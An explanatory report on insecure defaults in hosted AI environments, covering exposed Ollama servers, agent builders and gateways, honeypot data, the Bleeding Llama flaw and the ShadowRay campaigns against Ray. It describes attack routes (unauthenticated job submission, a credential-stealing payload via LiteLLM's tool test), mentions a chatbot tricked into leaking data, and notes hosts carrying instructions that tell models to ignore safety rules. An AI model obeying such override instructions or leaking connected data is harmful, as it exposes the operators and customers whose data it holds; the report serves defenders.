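# Secure default configuration of hosted AI environments

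## What a hosted AI environment contains and who sets its defaults

A hosted AI environment consists of the servers, accounts, storage and tools used to run an AI model for users over a network. The help window on a shop's website runs in one, and so does a bank's internal assistant. Organisations build them in two main ways. Some use a managed AI platform, which is a cloud provider's ready-made service for building or running models. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI (which Google Cloud now documents as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). Others rent a machine and install a model server, such as Ollama or vLLM, to answer requests to a model. Many do both, and add agent tools that let the model look things up or act in other systems.

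All of these parts have settings, and a default is the value a setting has before anyone changes it. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes configuration as an interface that prompts users to specify how the system should operate. On that view, a default is an answer filled in ahead of time. The defaults that matter a great deal for security include who can reach the service, whether it requires a password, which files it is allowed to open, and what it records. An environment is secure by default when it is safe unless the operator deliberately makes it unsafe, though laws and official baselines word this differently.

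### The layers

The lowest layer is the machine, usually a slice of a larger computer in the provider's data centre, with its own operating system. Programs on it often run in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. One setting is which user account the program runs under. The administrator account, called root, can change anything within its reach.

The network layer determines who can connect. A firewall filters traffic, and each program also has a setting that controls whether it accepts connections only from its own machine or on every address the machine has. A service is *exposed* when anyone on the public internet can reach it. An exposed service may still require a password, and it is *open* if it responds without any credential.

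Identity covers accounts and their permissions. Some accounts belong to people, while service accounts belong to software. Under the principle of least privilege, a service account should have only the permissions its task requires. Programs often authenticate with an API key, a secret string that gives them access to a service and identifies the account to bill. Storage holds the model's files, its training data, past conversations and any reference documents the model uses, and storage settings determine who may read them.

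The model server or managed platform sits above these. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, divide the self-hosted version into inference engines that do the computing, serving frameworks that host models and route requests, user interfaces, and developer tools such as Jupyter notebooks. From the official documentation of 15 such products, they collected 158 endpoints, the addresses at which a program takes commands. Some endpoints send questions to the model, but others load or delete models, upload files or start training jobs, so a single authentication setting can control access to much more than chat.

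Agent tools extend the model's reach further, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server, the program that makes the connection, may edit files or query a database for the model. Kraishan writes in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) that the server's code runs with the user's own credentials, network position and file system. The tool can therefore generally open anything the user can.

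The last layer is the logs, which record who called which service, when, and with what result. Without them, an operator may never learn that something went wrong.

### Who answers for which layer

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under an arrangement they call shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine manages its operating system, updates, installed software and firewall rules. A customer who uses Amazon's managed storage has no operating system to manage, but still sets the permissions and chooses among the encryption options. Microsoft lists data, endpoints, accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility under every type of cloud service.

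The same logic carries over to AI. For a finished application such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole stack, while on its Azure AI platform it shares responsibility for model design, tuning and integration. For its own platform, Google Cloud secures the infrastructure and leaves access control and the monitoring of applications to the customer. Combining the published divisions gives roughly this picture:

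| Layer | Rented machine with the customer's own model server | Managed AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Provider runs the hardware; customer runs the operating system | Provider runs both; customer may have to select current software images |
| Network | Customer configures the firewall that the provider supplies | Provider secures the service; customer can add restrictions |
| Identity | Customer sets permissions with the provider's tools | Customer sets permissions with the provider's tools |
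| Storage | Customer sets access and encryption options | Customer sets access and encryption options |
| Model server or platform | Customer installs, configures and updates it | Provider runs it; customer selects the model |
| Agent tools | Customer selects, configures and runs them | Customer selects and configures them; provider may supply a catalogue |
| Logs | Customer monitors its machine and applications | Provider monitors the platform; customer monitors its applications |

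Responsibility is harder to assign in real systems, because several companies may be involved in one application. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes a way to divide it. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer-facing chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such tricks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping the damage within one customer's area, and the application developer for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for having decided which data it could reach.

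The industry has not settled on one way to divide responsibility. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its own matrix marks the customer's part in the information, application and platform layers as "Shared" for finished applications, managed platforms and agent platforms. A month later, the Cloud Security Alliance published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), which draws on a scheme that distributes 247 control objectives across five roles.

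None of these schemes establishes who chose a setting's default value. Microsoft notes that a provider may expose a security control to the customer as a configuration option. The customer is then responsible for the setting, but the provider chose its default. Google Cloud (2025) divides its protections into those that work without configuration and optional ones that customers should add themselves. In practice, an optional protection is off by default.

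### Flaw, misconfiguration and insecure default

An outsider can get into a hosted AI environment through a flaw in the code, a mistake by the operator or an insecure default. People often treat these as the same problem, but they need different fixes.

A flaw in code makes software do something its developers never intended. Hou and colleagues cite one in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032, as an example of remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. (A CVE is a public identifier for one known security weakness in a product.) To fix such a flaw, the maker corrects the code and operators install the update.

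In a misconfiguration, the software works as designed, but a setting gives more access than the operator intended. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 breach at Microsoft, where a misconfigured storage container let outsiders in without a login. Somebody had to change the setting on that system, because no update would have fixed it.

An insecure default is a permissive setting that the maker shipped. One example is in Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* describes a version whose management interfaces require no credential unless the operator turns authentication on, so anyone who can reach them over the network can run code. VulnCheck rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The software worked as designed, and an operator who installed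 it unchanged had made no choice about authentication. The effective fix here is for the maker to change the default, since that one change applies to every later installation.

In a running system, an operator's mistake is hard to distinguish from a maker's insecure default. A service left on a permissive default gives more access than its operator intended, so it also counts as misconfigured, and a researcher who scans it from outside usually cannot tell whether the operator chose a setting or inherited it. Jansen (2018), in *Security By Default*, a master's project that compared default configurations, observed that what looks like misconfiguration in network services generally could stem from an insecure default. Calling the problem misconfiguration leaves thousands of operators to fix it one at a time.

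The formal name for an insecure default is CWE-1188, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE number identifies a kind of weakness, while a CVE number identifies a single instance. MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers products that start with an insecure default that the installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. The entry dates from 2019 and was titled "Insecure Default Initialization of Resource" until October 2023. VulnCheck still uses that title for Ray, but the current one is "Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default".

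The class covers more than settings screens. In MITRE's worked example, the programmer of a login page never set a starting value for the variable that records whether a visitor is authorised, so a visitor could supply one. The fix is to start it at "false". Another case in the entry is closer to hosted AI. It involves a database browser whose default mode opens a web server to the network and allows database queries. MITRE says only that the harm varies widely with what the product controls, so an operator cannot judge urgency from the entry's number alone.

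### How a default reaches the user

In the simplest case, the software's maker writes a default value into the program or its configuration file, and that value applies unless the operator sets another.

Operators often never see a program's factory defaults, because an official guide or ready-made container image has already replaced them. Anyone who copies a command from the guide or downloads the image also adopts its author's settings, which are frequently lax. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) covers widely used images of every kind, not only AI ones, from the largest public container library. An automated checker found at least one departure from a standard security checklist in 98.0% of them. That figure overstates the danger, since one of the most common findings was a missing health check, which exposes nothing. But running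 as root was also among the most common, and the checker flagged a credential stored in a file or environment variable in 10,303 images, about a fifth.

Every copy of an image starts with the same contents, including any insecure settings. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 AI services under a single web domain, served from two network addresses. Observing from outside, they inferred that such clusters come from prebuilt containers or setup scripts. If they are right, one person's settings were copied into thousands of installations. Images also become outdated. Google Cloud issues new versions of its prebuilt images as people find weaknesses in them, but customers have to make sure that their services use the latest version.

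In a cloud console's quick setup, the user fills in a short form and the provider sets everything the form leaves out, including supporting pieces such as a storage area or service account that the user may not know exist. A managed service can also inherit settings from the services it is built on, often without the user's knowledge, as Tenable's *The AI Security Dilemma* points out.

### Why defaults stay, and why makers choose open ones

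Most people don't change default settings. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) describes an informal survey of several hundred Microsoft Word users, who emailed in the file that stored their settings. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings, even though automatic saving, which protects against lost work, was off by default. People who could find that file were probably more comfortable with computers than most, so the share among all users may have been even lower.

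System administrators are better trained, but they too change only a fraction of the settings they could. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the settings of many thousands of installations of a commercial storage system, and checked the pattern against smaller samples from the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Depending on the product, only 6.1% to 16.7% of the parameters had been set by more than half of users. This is partly because there are so many parameters. MySQL 5.6 had 461, and one part of the data-processing system Hadoop went from 17 in 2006 to 173 in 2013. Xu and colleagues also studied 620 configuration problems that users had reported, and found that between 17.5% and 53.3% of the errors came from users keeping a default that did not suit the conditions in which the software ran. The study is evidence that professionals leave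 wrong defaults in place, but it did not single out security settings, so it provides little evidence of how often those defaults lead to breaches.

Changing default settings takes knowledge as well as effort. Busch and colleagues read 316 questions posted on the Stack Exchange forums about hardening, which means tightening a system's settings. In 67 of them the poster lacked general knowledge, and in 73 the poster could not decide between options. Some feared breaking something that worked. One, for example, wanted to switch off an unused web server and asked whether this would harm another program. Only six posts gave distrust of default settings as a motive. The sample favors diligent users, because people who never think about a default don't post questions about it.

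According to MITRE, developers leave a product as open as possible out of the box to make it easy to use, and assume that the administrator can or should change the settings. Jansen likewise describes defaults meant to get the user running quickly or to demonstrate a working setup. Authentication delays this because somebody has to create a credential and deliver it before the first request succeeds. Sometimes the developers do not know the right value. Xu and colleagues quote a discussion among Hadoop's programmers in which one of them, unsure what to pick, proposes "how about making it configurable?"

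Makers also assume a trusted network. Hou and colleagues observe that frameworks intended for local or development use often expose their internal interfaces without authentication. This is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but not once the same program moves to a rented server with a public address and keeps the same setting. The maker is then relying on the administrator to tighten the setting, while the administrator may well assume that the default is already sensible.

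### A chatbot built on defaults

Imagine a firm of twelve people that sells garden furniture and wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. One employee sets it up in an afternoon. She rents a machine through the cloud provider's quick-setup form and downloads a container image with a model server inside. She copies the delivery records into cloud storage, where the chatbot can consult them, and connects an agent tool that looks up orders. For harder questions the chatbot calls a larger model on a managed platform, using an API key. She types in a project name, a region and a payment card number, and accepts everything else. By evening the chatbot is answering customers, and seven choices are in force that nobody at the firm made:

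1. The addresses on which the model server accepts connections, which the publisher of the container image chose.
2. Whether the model server asks callers for a credential, which its maker chose.
3. The user account under which the container runs, again the image publisher's choice.
4. The permissions of the service account that the quick-setup form created for the machine, which the cloud provider chose.
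5. Who may read the stored delivery records, also the cloud provider's choice.
6. What the order-lookup tool may do besides looking up orders, which the tool's author chose.
7. How long the API key stays valid, how much it can spend and what the platform records about its use, which the platform's provider chose.

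## Model servers and agent tools open to the internet

The first choice on the furniture firm's list was which network addresses its model server should listen on. This largely determines who can use the server, because many model servers don't authenticate users.

### Listening addresses and ports

A server *listens* when it waits for other programs to connect to it at a particular address and port. A computer has an address on each network it belongs to, plus 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, which refers only to the computer itself. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A server set to listen on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every address the machine has, and on a rented machine one of those is often public.

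A port is a number that distinguishes one service from others on the same machine. Most products have a default port, such as 11434 for Ollama and 8000 for vLLM, so anyone can look for a product by trying its port on one address after another. Internet-wide scanners index AI services within hours of their going online, according to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026).

An operator may have good reason to let a model server listen on more than 127.0.0.1. If the furniture firm's website runs on a different machine from its model server, the two have to connect over a network. The operator could give the server its private address, which only neighbouring machines can reach. Using 0.0.0.0 is easier because nobody has to look up an address, and it does little harm while a firewall blocks the port from outside. A stranger gets in when the server listens on a public address, no firewall blocks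 the port, and the server requires no credential. Each condition depends on a separate default, and different companies may set those defaults.

### Ollama's two defaults

Ollama does not check callers' credentials by default, as The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports, so its main protection is the address it listens on. Published accounts disagree about the default address. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, and *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the data-security company Cyera, gives the address as 0.0.0.0. Ollama's own documentation gives it as 127.0.0.1, port 11434. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* also give 127.0.0.1.

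The confusion probably arises because people install Ollama in two ways, with different results. The ordinary installer sets up a server that listens on 127.0.0.1. A container has its own internal network and its own localhost, so a server listening only there would be unreachable even from the machine that runs the container. Ollama's container image therefore sets the address to 0.0.0.0. This opens the server only to the container's internal network until the operator also *publishes* a port, which links a port on the machine to one inside the container. The command in Ollama's container instructions publishes port 11434 without naming an address. Docker, whose software runs the container, warns in its manual that publishing ports "is insecure by default", because the port becomes available to the outside world as well as to the host machine. Putting 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number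 would keep it local.

By default, Ollama's installer sets up a server that is closed to the network, while its container command starts one that listens on all of the machine's network addresses. The container is popular, with 100 million downloads from Docker Hub according to Cyera, but far fewer servers are running because automated systems download the same image many times.

Before version 28 of Docker, another machine on the same local network could sometimes reach container ports that the operator had never published. Docker now blocks that traffic by default. The change does not affect published ports, so Ollama's container command still opens the server.

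With the ordinary installer, setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 opens the Ollama server to other machines. Ollama's help page uses this change as its example of how to change settings on a Mac or on Linux, and other guides repeat it. *How to Deploy Large Language Models (LLMs) with Ollama*, by the cloud server company Vultr, recommends the value for letting other machines connect. *How to set up a provider*, a guide for users of the website-building system Drupal, has the reader open port 11434 in the machine's firewall and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. These two steps remove the firewall's protection and Ollama's default restriction on outside connections, and Ollama has no built-in password.

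A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 can also be exposed to the internet through a proxy or tunnel. Ollama's help page shows how to put Ollama behind Nginx, ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, which can all accept requests at a public address and forward them to port 11434 on the same machine. None of the three examples adds a password, and the forwarded requests reach Ollama from localhost.

### Counting open servers

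Hou and colleagues surveyed exposed AI services in two steps. They first used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, and identified each product by signs such as its usual port, its page title or a phrase in its responses. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services across 15 frameworks, including 155,423 Ollama servers. This first step measured only exposure.

To learn how many were open, they drew a sample from each framework, large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and sent requests without credentials to the documented endpoints. They left out two frameworks whose interfaces vary too much between installations to compare. The results for six of the other 13 were:

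| Framework | Services found | Sampled | Responded without a credential | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 80.47% |
| Gradio (web demos of models) | 9,729 | 370 | 60 | 16.22% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 13.98% |
| ComfyUI (image generation) | 15,219 | 375 | 42 | 11.20% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 | 2.76% |
| Open WebUI (a chat page, often in front of Ollama) | 37,242 | 381 | 2 | 0.52% |

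The Ollama figure comes from a sample of 384 servers, so it has some sampling error. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.8047 × 0.1953/384), or about 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 76.5% to 84.4%. Applied to all 155,423 servers, this range means that about 119,000 to 131,000 responded to strangers.

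Ollama accounts for 94% of the estimated 133,000 or so open services in the 13 frameworks. This estimate multiplies each framework's rate of open services by the number of services found. For vLLM, ten responses are too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of the range, about 5%, would mean only about 300 open servers.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Some of FOFA's entries may have been out of date or wrongly identified, and Hou and colleagues do not describe removing honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A server that failed to respond may have required a password, but it may equally have been switched off or have kept its interface at a different address.

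It is also unclear how much a response proves. On the sampled Ollama servers, the endpoint that lists installed models responded in 75% of cases, the one that generates text in 57%, the one that deletes models in 28%, and the one that reports the version number in 2%. These differences more likely reflect how the probes were built than, as Hou and colleagues suggest, operators locking some functions down. Ollama has no setting that switches off single functions, and operators are unlikely to have hidden the version number, which is among the least sensitive things a server can reveal. Applying the text-generation rate gives a more cautious estimate of 81,000 to 97,000 servers that would run a model for a stranger.

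Like any outside scan, the probes could not show whether an operator had chosen the setting, and they did not look for signs of misuse. The rate for Ollama is about 150 times that for Open WebUI, but the survey was not designed to test whether their defaults caused the difference.

### Servers that come and go

Hou and colleagues took a snapshot, whereas *Silent Brothers* followed Ollama servers for 293 days. The project, run jointly by the scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

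Most of these hosts were online only now and then. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76% of all the observations. Another 36% appeared only once. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day, so the scans recorded at most 24,700 different hosts on an average day, a seventh of the headline figure.

Some of the hosts that appeared once may be the same machines under new addresses, since home internet connections often change theirs. One classification put 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include household broadband. Another put 32% on large cloud providers and 32% on telecom or residential networks. The network type was unknown for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Network type affects how the problem can be fixed. A cloud provider can contact its customer or disconnect the machine, but a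 security team may be unable to reach anyone responsible for an open server in someone's home.

SentinelLABS also reports that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability of a model to request actions from other software, and it rates tools combined with missing authentication as the most severe risk it found. The label comes from information the server provides about its models, and it means that a model can produce a request for a tool, which a separate program has to carry out. A hobbyist who downloads a recent model therefore advertises tool calling without having connected any tools. The share of hosts where a stranger could reach files or databases is probably well below 48%, though the scan gives no figure for it.

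The more certain harm is the loss of computing power. Anyone who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing messages, while its owner pays for the electricity. About 5,000 hosts would be well suited to this because they had models running and were online 87% of the time on average. At least 201 hosts carried standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. If a server is also connected to documents, as the furniture firm's is to delivery records, a stranger may be able to obtain their contents by asking the model.

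### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to about 300,000. The lowest comes from Cisco researchers, who in 2025 demonstrated a detection tool built on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. They were not trying to count every exposed server. About a fifth of the servers they found were hosting models that responded. The highest count comes from Cyera, which does not explain how it arrived at the number.

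| Source | Figure | How and when | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | about 1,100 | Shodan search, 2025 | Exposed servers |
| Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | FOFA index, 20 April 2025 | Exposed servers |
| Hou and colleagues, extrapolated | 119,000 to 131,000 | Sample of 384 | Servers that responded without a credential |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Censys scans over 293 days | Every host seen at least once |
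| Cyera | about 300,000 | Method not given, May 2026 | Exposed servers |

Counts of exposed servers differ partly because researchers use different search engines and queries. The search engines scan the internet at different speeds and keep old records for different lengths of time. A query limited to port 11434 misses servers on other ports, while a broader one picks up unrelated services.

The time window matters at least as much. A count of every host seen over ten months keeps growing as machines come and go, even if the number online at any time stays the same. For this reason alone, the SentinelLABS total is seven times its daily average.

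Several of the figures count exposed servers, which readers often mistake for open ones. The error is fairly small for Ollama, because most exposed servers respond to anyone. It would be very large for Open WebUI, where only about 200 of 37,242 exposed services are open. Cyera's figure may reflect real growth between 2025 and 2026, but without a stated method, nobody can distinguish growth from a wider search or a longer window. The sampled figure from Hou and colleagues is the best available estimate of open servers, though it is more than a year and a half old.

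### Agent builders, gateways and tool servers

A model server open to the internet mostly lets outsiders use its computing power and read whatever information the model has been given. Exposed agent software can give them more access, because much of it is built to run code or operate other systems.

Langflow and Flowise are programs for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Before version 3 introduced user accounts in 2025, Flowise required no login unless the operator had set a username and password. Langflow came with automatic login switched on, which gave every visitor the administrator's account. Its function for checking code also let outsiders run programs on the server without logging in (CVE-2025-3248), until its developers required authentication for that function in 2025.

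LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from an organisation's applications to many model providers and typically holds the keys to all of them. It checks callers only if the operator has set a master key. One of its features tests whether a tool server works. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that when the tool server runs on the same machine, the test starts a program named in the incoming request. The feature works as intended, but if the gateway lets strangers use it, they can run any program they choose.

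That feature involves the Model Context Protocol, which has two ways of connecting a tool. In one, the MCP server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges data directly with the program that started it, so it has no port for a scanner to find. In the other, it listens on a network address like any web service. The protocol's specification recommends that local servers listen on 127.0.0.1 but makes authorisation optional, so in practice each server's author decides whether to require it. The LiteLLM case shows that the first arrangement is safe only as long as no network service will start such programs at a stranger's request.

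OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate its user's files and accounts, illustrates a different weakness, trust in localhost. Software with this weakness treats any connection from its own machine as coming from the owner. That is sensible until the owner puts a forwarding program such as Nginx in front, which makes connections from the whole internet appear to come from the same machine. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy to catch several kinds of attack, including one that exploits this trust. OpenClaw's control service, or gateway, uses port 18789. At the end of January 2026, its developers removed the option of running the gateway without authentication.

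The makers of Langflow, Flowise and OpenClaw moved towards requiring a credential, as Ray's makers eventually did. The changes apply to new versions, so an operator who never updates keeps the old behaviour.

### What decoys recorded

Scans count the available targets, and honeypots give some idea of who visits them. A honeypot has no real users, so every request comes from someone searching for targets. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a honeypot called InferD on a single server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and OpenClaw. InferD had no model behind it. It sent prepared replies and recorded what each visitor tried to do. The operating system blocked new outgoing connections so that attackers could not use the server against anyone else.

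The first probes arrived within hours, without any advertising. Over the eight weeks, InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were only for the front page or the list of models. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, the kind that supply researchers with their counts. Visitors who requested particular models mostly wanted ones small enough for a home graphics card. This suggests they were looking for cheap computing power, although a decoy posing as Ollama would attract such requests anyway.

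The serious attacks came from very few addresses. Three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway, about 2.5% of the total. Each request carried a hidden program for the connection-testing feature described above. Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the program and found that it was a tool for collecting credentials. On a real gateway, it would have searched the machine for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, and then used the machine's cloud identity to look for more. It would have returned what it found inside an ordinary-looking reply, so a defender who watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed it. A second version appeared three days later with added support for Microsoft's cloud, which suggests that someone was still developing the tool.

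No one was seen using the credentials planted in the decoy, and no visitor carried out a multi-step session with the imitation agent tools. Neither result is reassuring, because the researchers had not circulated the credentials where thieves would look for them, and a skilled attacker can recognise the decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning. The researchers present the deployment as a test of the decoy, and a single server over eight weeks cannot show how common such attacks are.

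GreyNoise, a company that operates honeypots around the world, found a similar pattern with a larger set of decoys. It recorded about 91,000 sessions against imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. About 80,000 of them came from two addresses, during eleven days of testing for reachable models. In both cases a handful of sources produced most of the determined activity, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. An open server will be scanned on its first day, so an operator who plans to add a password the following week leaves it unprotected against the first scans.

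### How an open server makes a code flaw worse

A software flaw is dangerous only to the extent that an attacker can reach it. The clearest recent example in Ollama is CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera discovered and named Bleeding Llama. It affects versions before 0.17.1 and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. When the server converts a model file whose stated size is wrong, it can copy neighbouring memory into the new model, which can then be sent elsewhere through Ollama's function for sharing models. According to NVD, the leaked memory may include API keys, the instructions given to the model and other users' conversations.

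Neither of the two functions involved requires a credential, so the server's listening address determines who can exploit the flaw. Anyone on the internet can send requests to an open server, but if the server listens only on 127.0.0.1, an attacker would first need some way to send them from that machine. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-37032, followed the same pattern. Hammouchi and Lenzini say it could be exploited remotely, with full administrator rights, because of the practice of running Ollama on 0.0.0.0.

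Cyera and The Hacker News both report around 300,000 affected servers, but that figure counts exposed servers, and nobody has published how many of them were running an old version. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation of the flaw. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because an operator who keeps no logs would be unlikely to notice a leak of this kind.

Operators also learned of the flaw late. According to Cyera's timeline, its researchers reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and Ollama had a fix on 25 February, but the CVE entry appeared only on 1 May, 65 days after the fix. The day after the fix, one of the researchers warned Ollama that users would not know the update was urgent if Ollama released it without marking it as a security matter. The delay mattered little for someone whose server listened only on 127.0.0.1, but an operator with an open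 server was exposed for those two months without any public notice to act on.

Ollama's update process made this worse for rented machines, most of which run Linux. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows, but on Linux the operator has to run the installer again. The open servers in data centres, which needed the fix most, were therefore the least likely to get it automatically.

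Automatic updates carry their own risk, even when the port is closed. The Hacker News describes two further flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, which fails to verify that an update is genuine. An attacker who controls the server's reply to an update request could install a program that runs at every login, even if Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1. The flaws were still unpatched in May 2026, and Windows users were advised to turn off automatic updates, which meant installing the fix for Bleeding Llama by hand.

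## How Ray moved from no authentication to authentication by default

Ollama's developers treated Bleeding Llama as a flaw and fixed it within weeks. Ray's best-known weakness was that it did not check who was sending it work, but Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, held that no check was needed because nobody should run Ray where strangers can reach it. Ray's developers added a check two years later, after two attack campaigns, and are now turning it on by default in stages.

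### Why reaching Ray means running code

A large model may not fit in the memory of one machine. Ray, an open-source project hosted by the PyTorch Foundation, lets programmers run a Python program on many machines at once. According to the foundation, programmers use Ray for tasks such as preparing data, training models and running them for users, on anything from a single machine to thousands.

The machines form a cluster, in which a head node coordinates the work and worker nodes carry it out. Users submit jobs through an interface that shares port 8265 with the dashboard, a web page that shows the cluster's state. A job can contain any commands, and Ray runs them. Without authentication, anyone who can connect to that port can run programs on the cluster and use whatever data and passwords its machines hold.

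### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five weaknesses in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of authentication and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale disputed it, and the entry is still labeled "disputed", which means the CVE program takes no side.

Two days after the entry appeared, Anyscale explained its position in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray exists to run code that users send it, so anyone allowed to contact the dashboard is already allowed to run code. Anyscale therefore argued that the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster, and that operators must keep the cluster out of reach of untrusted machines, including the public internet. It also worried that a login would create a "facade of security" that users would rely on instead of securing their networks. It conceded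 that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

The critics argued from how people use Ray. Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, asked industry experts about the job interface and found that they had not heard of it or the CVE. Oligo also pointed out that Ray's guide for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, encouraged users to have the dashboard listen on 0.0.0.0. As with Ollama's container, exposure also required a forwarded port, and Oligo found deployment templates that set one up.

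Neil Carpenter of Orca Security suggested that if Ray was not going to authenticate callers, it could at least block connections from outside its immediate part of the network by default (Kime, 2024, *ShadowRay Vulnerability*).

Anyscale was right that a program that runs any code it receives belongs on a closed network, even with a password. But the company gave no evidence that a login would make users careless, and its argument depended on thousands of operators building a network boundary that Ray neither supplied nor checked for. Anyscale's paying customers didn't have to build one, because the clusters it hosted for them had authentication enabled. A platform provider can also supply the boundary, as Red Hat now does in OpenShift AI 3.0, which isolates Ray clusters by default.

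Many scanning tools skip entries labelled as disputed, and Oligo found that OSV, Google's database of weaknesses in open-source software, did not list this one at all. An operator could therefore scan a Ray cluster, get a clean result and still have no authentication. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now covers the weakness, and it still noted the dispute in October 2026. According to Kime, Orca got around the problem by reporting the missing authentication as a risky setting.

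### ShadowRay

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were using the missing authentication to take over Ray clusters, and named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. The earliest trace dates from 5 September 2023, when someone opened a remote-control connection from a compromised cluster. The CVE entry was published twelve weeks later, so the attackers did not learn of the weakness from it.

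Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Its headline refers to thousands of servers, which is possible because one cluster can contain many machines. Censys' independent *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports only 315 exposed hosts on 28 March, 77% of which also displayed a login page. Ray had no login at the time, so those pages must have belonged to other software, in some cases perhaps a proxy protecting the dashboard. If all of them were protecting it, only about 70 hosts were open. Censys may have missed some clusters, and some owners may have closed theirs after reading Oligo's report two days earlier, but only Oligo's observations support the figure of hundreds of compromised clusters.

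The attackers mostly took computing power. Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running programs that mined cryptocurrency or gave outsiders remote control. Oligo also saw evidence that attackers had copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. It found much more within their reach:

- credentials for production databases
- private keys for logging in to other machines
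- access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- models in use, which an intruder could have copied or altered

Oligo does not establish how much of this the attackers used. Its estimate that the affected computing power was worth "almost a billion USD" is based on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, not on measured losses. At that price, about 1,165 machines would account for the whole sum.

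Anyscale responded that the clusters were misconfigured and released a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside. The company acknowledged that a clean result did not guarantee that every port was closed, since a firewall might forward a different one, and that a warning did not prove that the open port belonged to Ray. The tool also helped only operators who already suspected a problem and ran it.

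### The 2025 campaign

Ray kept the same default, and the attacks resumed. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and that may have been active since September 2024. Different attackers got in through the same unauthenticated job interface. They then used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread their software to every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to search for others. They limited processor use to about 60% so that owners would be less likely to notice.

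One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers obtained credentials that gave full control of a company's production database. On another system, they could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They also used compromised machines to flood other websites with traffic. They distributed their software through the code-hosting service GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November after Oligo reported them. Within days they moved to GitHub, another code-hosting service. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account two hours later.

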